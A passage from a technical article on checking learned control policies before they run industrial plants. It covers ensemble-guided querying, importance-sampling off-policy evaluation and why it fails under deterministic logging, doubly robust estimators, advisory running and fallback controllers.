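The researchers tested RENEW, which concentrates questions where an ensemble of models disagrees, on small puzzles and simple control tasks. In 10-by-10 mazes, the original model predicted 87.6% of moves correctly. After 1,600 answers, accuracy rose to 93.2% with evenly spread questions and to 97.2% with RENEW. On a box-pushing puzzle, evenly spread questions made the model worse, while RENEW improved it.

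Each comparison carries little information, though. When RENEW did not choose the questions, a model trained from scratch needed about a million answers to match one trained on 1,000 ordinary observations. A program that knew the true rules gave all the answers, so the experiments did not test human judgement. They measured prediction errors and uncertainty rather than policy returns, and none involved an industrial plant.

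### Estimating the return from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate a new policy's return from the existing controller's records, without a model of the plant. The basic method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce. For $M$ runs with returns $G_m$, the estimate is

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} G_m \prod_t \frac{\pi(u_t^m \mid x_t^m)}{\pi_0(u_t^m \mid x_t^m)},$$

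where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_0$ is the existing controller.

Suppose a batch involves one choice, low or high heat. Low heat earns 10 and high heat earns 20. If the existing controller chooses low heat 80% of the time, ten typical batches include eight with low heat and two with high. To evaluate a policy that chooses each half the time, the method weights each low-heat batch by $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and each high-heat batch by $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. The estimate is $(8 \times 0.625 \times 10 + 2 \times 2.5 \times 20)/10 = 15$, which is the policy's true average earnings per batch.

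However, Bloor and colleagues point out in their survey that most industrial controllers are deterministic, which means that a controller always chooses the same action in the same state. If the existing controller always chooses low heat, every record has a return of 10, and the estimates no longer depend on what high heat would do.

| How often the new policy chooses high heat | Estimated return | True return if high heat earns 20 | True return if high heat loses 50 |
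|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half the time | 5 | 15 | −20 |
| Always | 0 | 20 | −50 |

If the two controllers never choose the same action, every weight is zero, and so is the estimated return. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in systems that rank products or videos, this method gives unrecorded choices a reward of zero. The error makes new ranking policies look worse than they are, but it would make new controllers look better than they are in a plant whose rewards are all penalties, such as PC-Gym's cooled reactor, because zero is the best possible return there. The paper's remedy relies on the randomness of users' clicks, which has no obvious counterpart in a plant.

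Adding random variation to the existing controller's actions helps only with short runs. Suppose the controller takes its usual action 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time, and the new policy would choose the alternative at three of 60 steps. Only about one batch in 400,000 would match the new policy at every step.

Bloor and colleagues add that old records stop describing a plant when equipment wears or operation changes. More refined estimators reduce random error but do not solve these problems. One type, the *doubly robust* estimator, combines the weights with a fitted model's predictions. It relies entirely on the model for actions missing from the records, so it can repeat the error that the policy exploited. Offline evaluation can even rank policies wrongly, as it did in a pricing simulation described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) when the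 records did not cover the states the policies visited.

### Giving advice beside the existing controller

The last step before handing over control is *advisory running*. The policy receives live measurements and recommends actions, while the existing controller still runs the plant. This can expose faulty sensor connections, missing readings, slow calculations and recommendations that jump erratically. Operators can also see how often the policy disagrees with current practice and ask why.

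The benefit is much harder to measure. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) replayed 16 real batches from a machine that heats and moistens tobacco. At each step, an MPC controller received the recorded state, recommended an action and predicted the result with its own model. The replay then moved to the next recorded state, whatever the controller had recommended. The predicted temperatures and moisture stayed closer to their targets than the recorded ones did, but the controller had used the same model to choose its actions.

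A badly wrong model could do just as well in this test. For example, the phosphate model that predicts $1 + 0.5 \times \text{dose}$ could be tested at a load where the existing controller doses 2 units and measured phosphate is 2 mg/L. The model recommends no dosing and predicts 1 mg/L, which is the target. At the next step, measured phosphate is still 2 mg/L because the existing controller kept dosing, and the model repeats its recommendation. If operators followed it, phosphate would rise to 3 mg/L.

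A longer advisory run does not solve this problem. Suppose a policy for the one-setting reactor recommends raising the temperature by 0.5 °C every hour. If the policy were in control, it would take the reactor from 88 to 100 °C in a day. In an advisory run, the existing controller holds the reactor at 88 °C, so every recommendation starts from there and the policy never has to deal with the side reaction. A year of advisory running would produce thousands of recommendations but no measurements above 90 °C.

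Observing those states requires giving the policy some control. A plant with one reactor cannot try a new policy on a small share of its operations, as online companies can with their traffic. In the factory heating network, Lademann and colleagues let the policy act and returned control to the existing rules if the storage temperature left a fixed range (45 to 85 °C during production). A fallback like this limits the danger of a trial, but it would not stop a policy that wastes money while keeping the temperature within the range.
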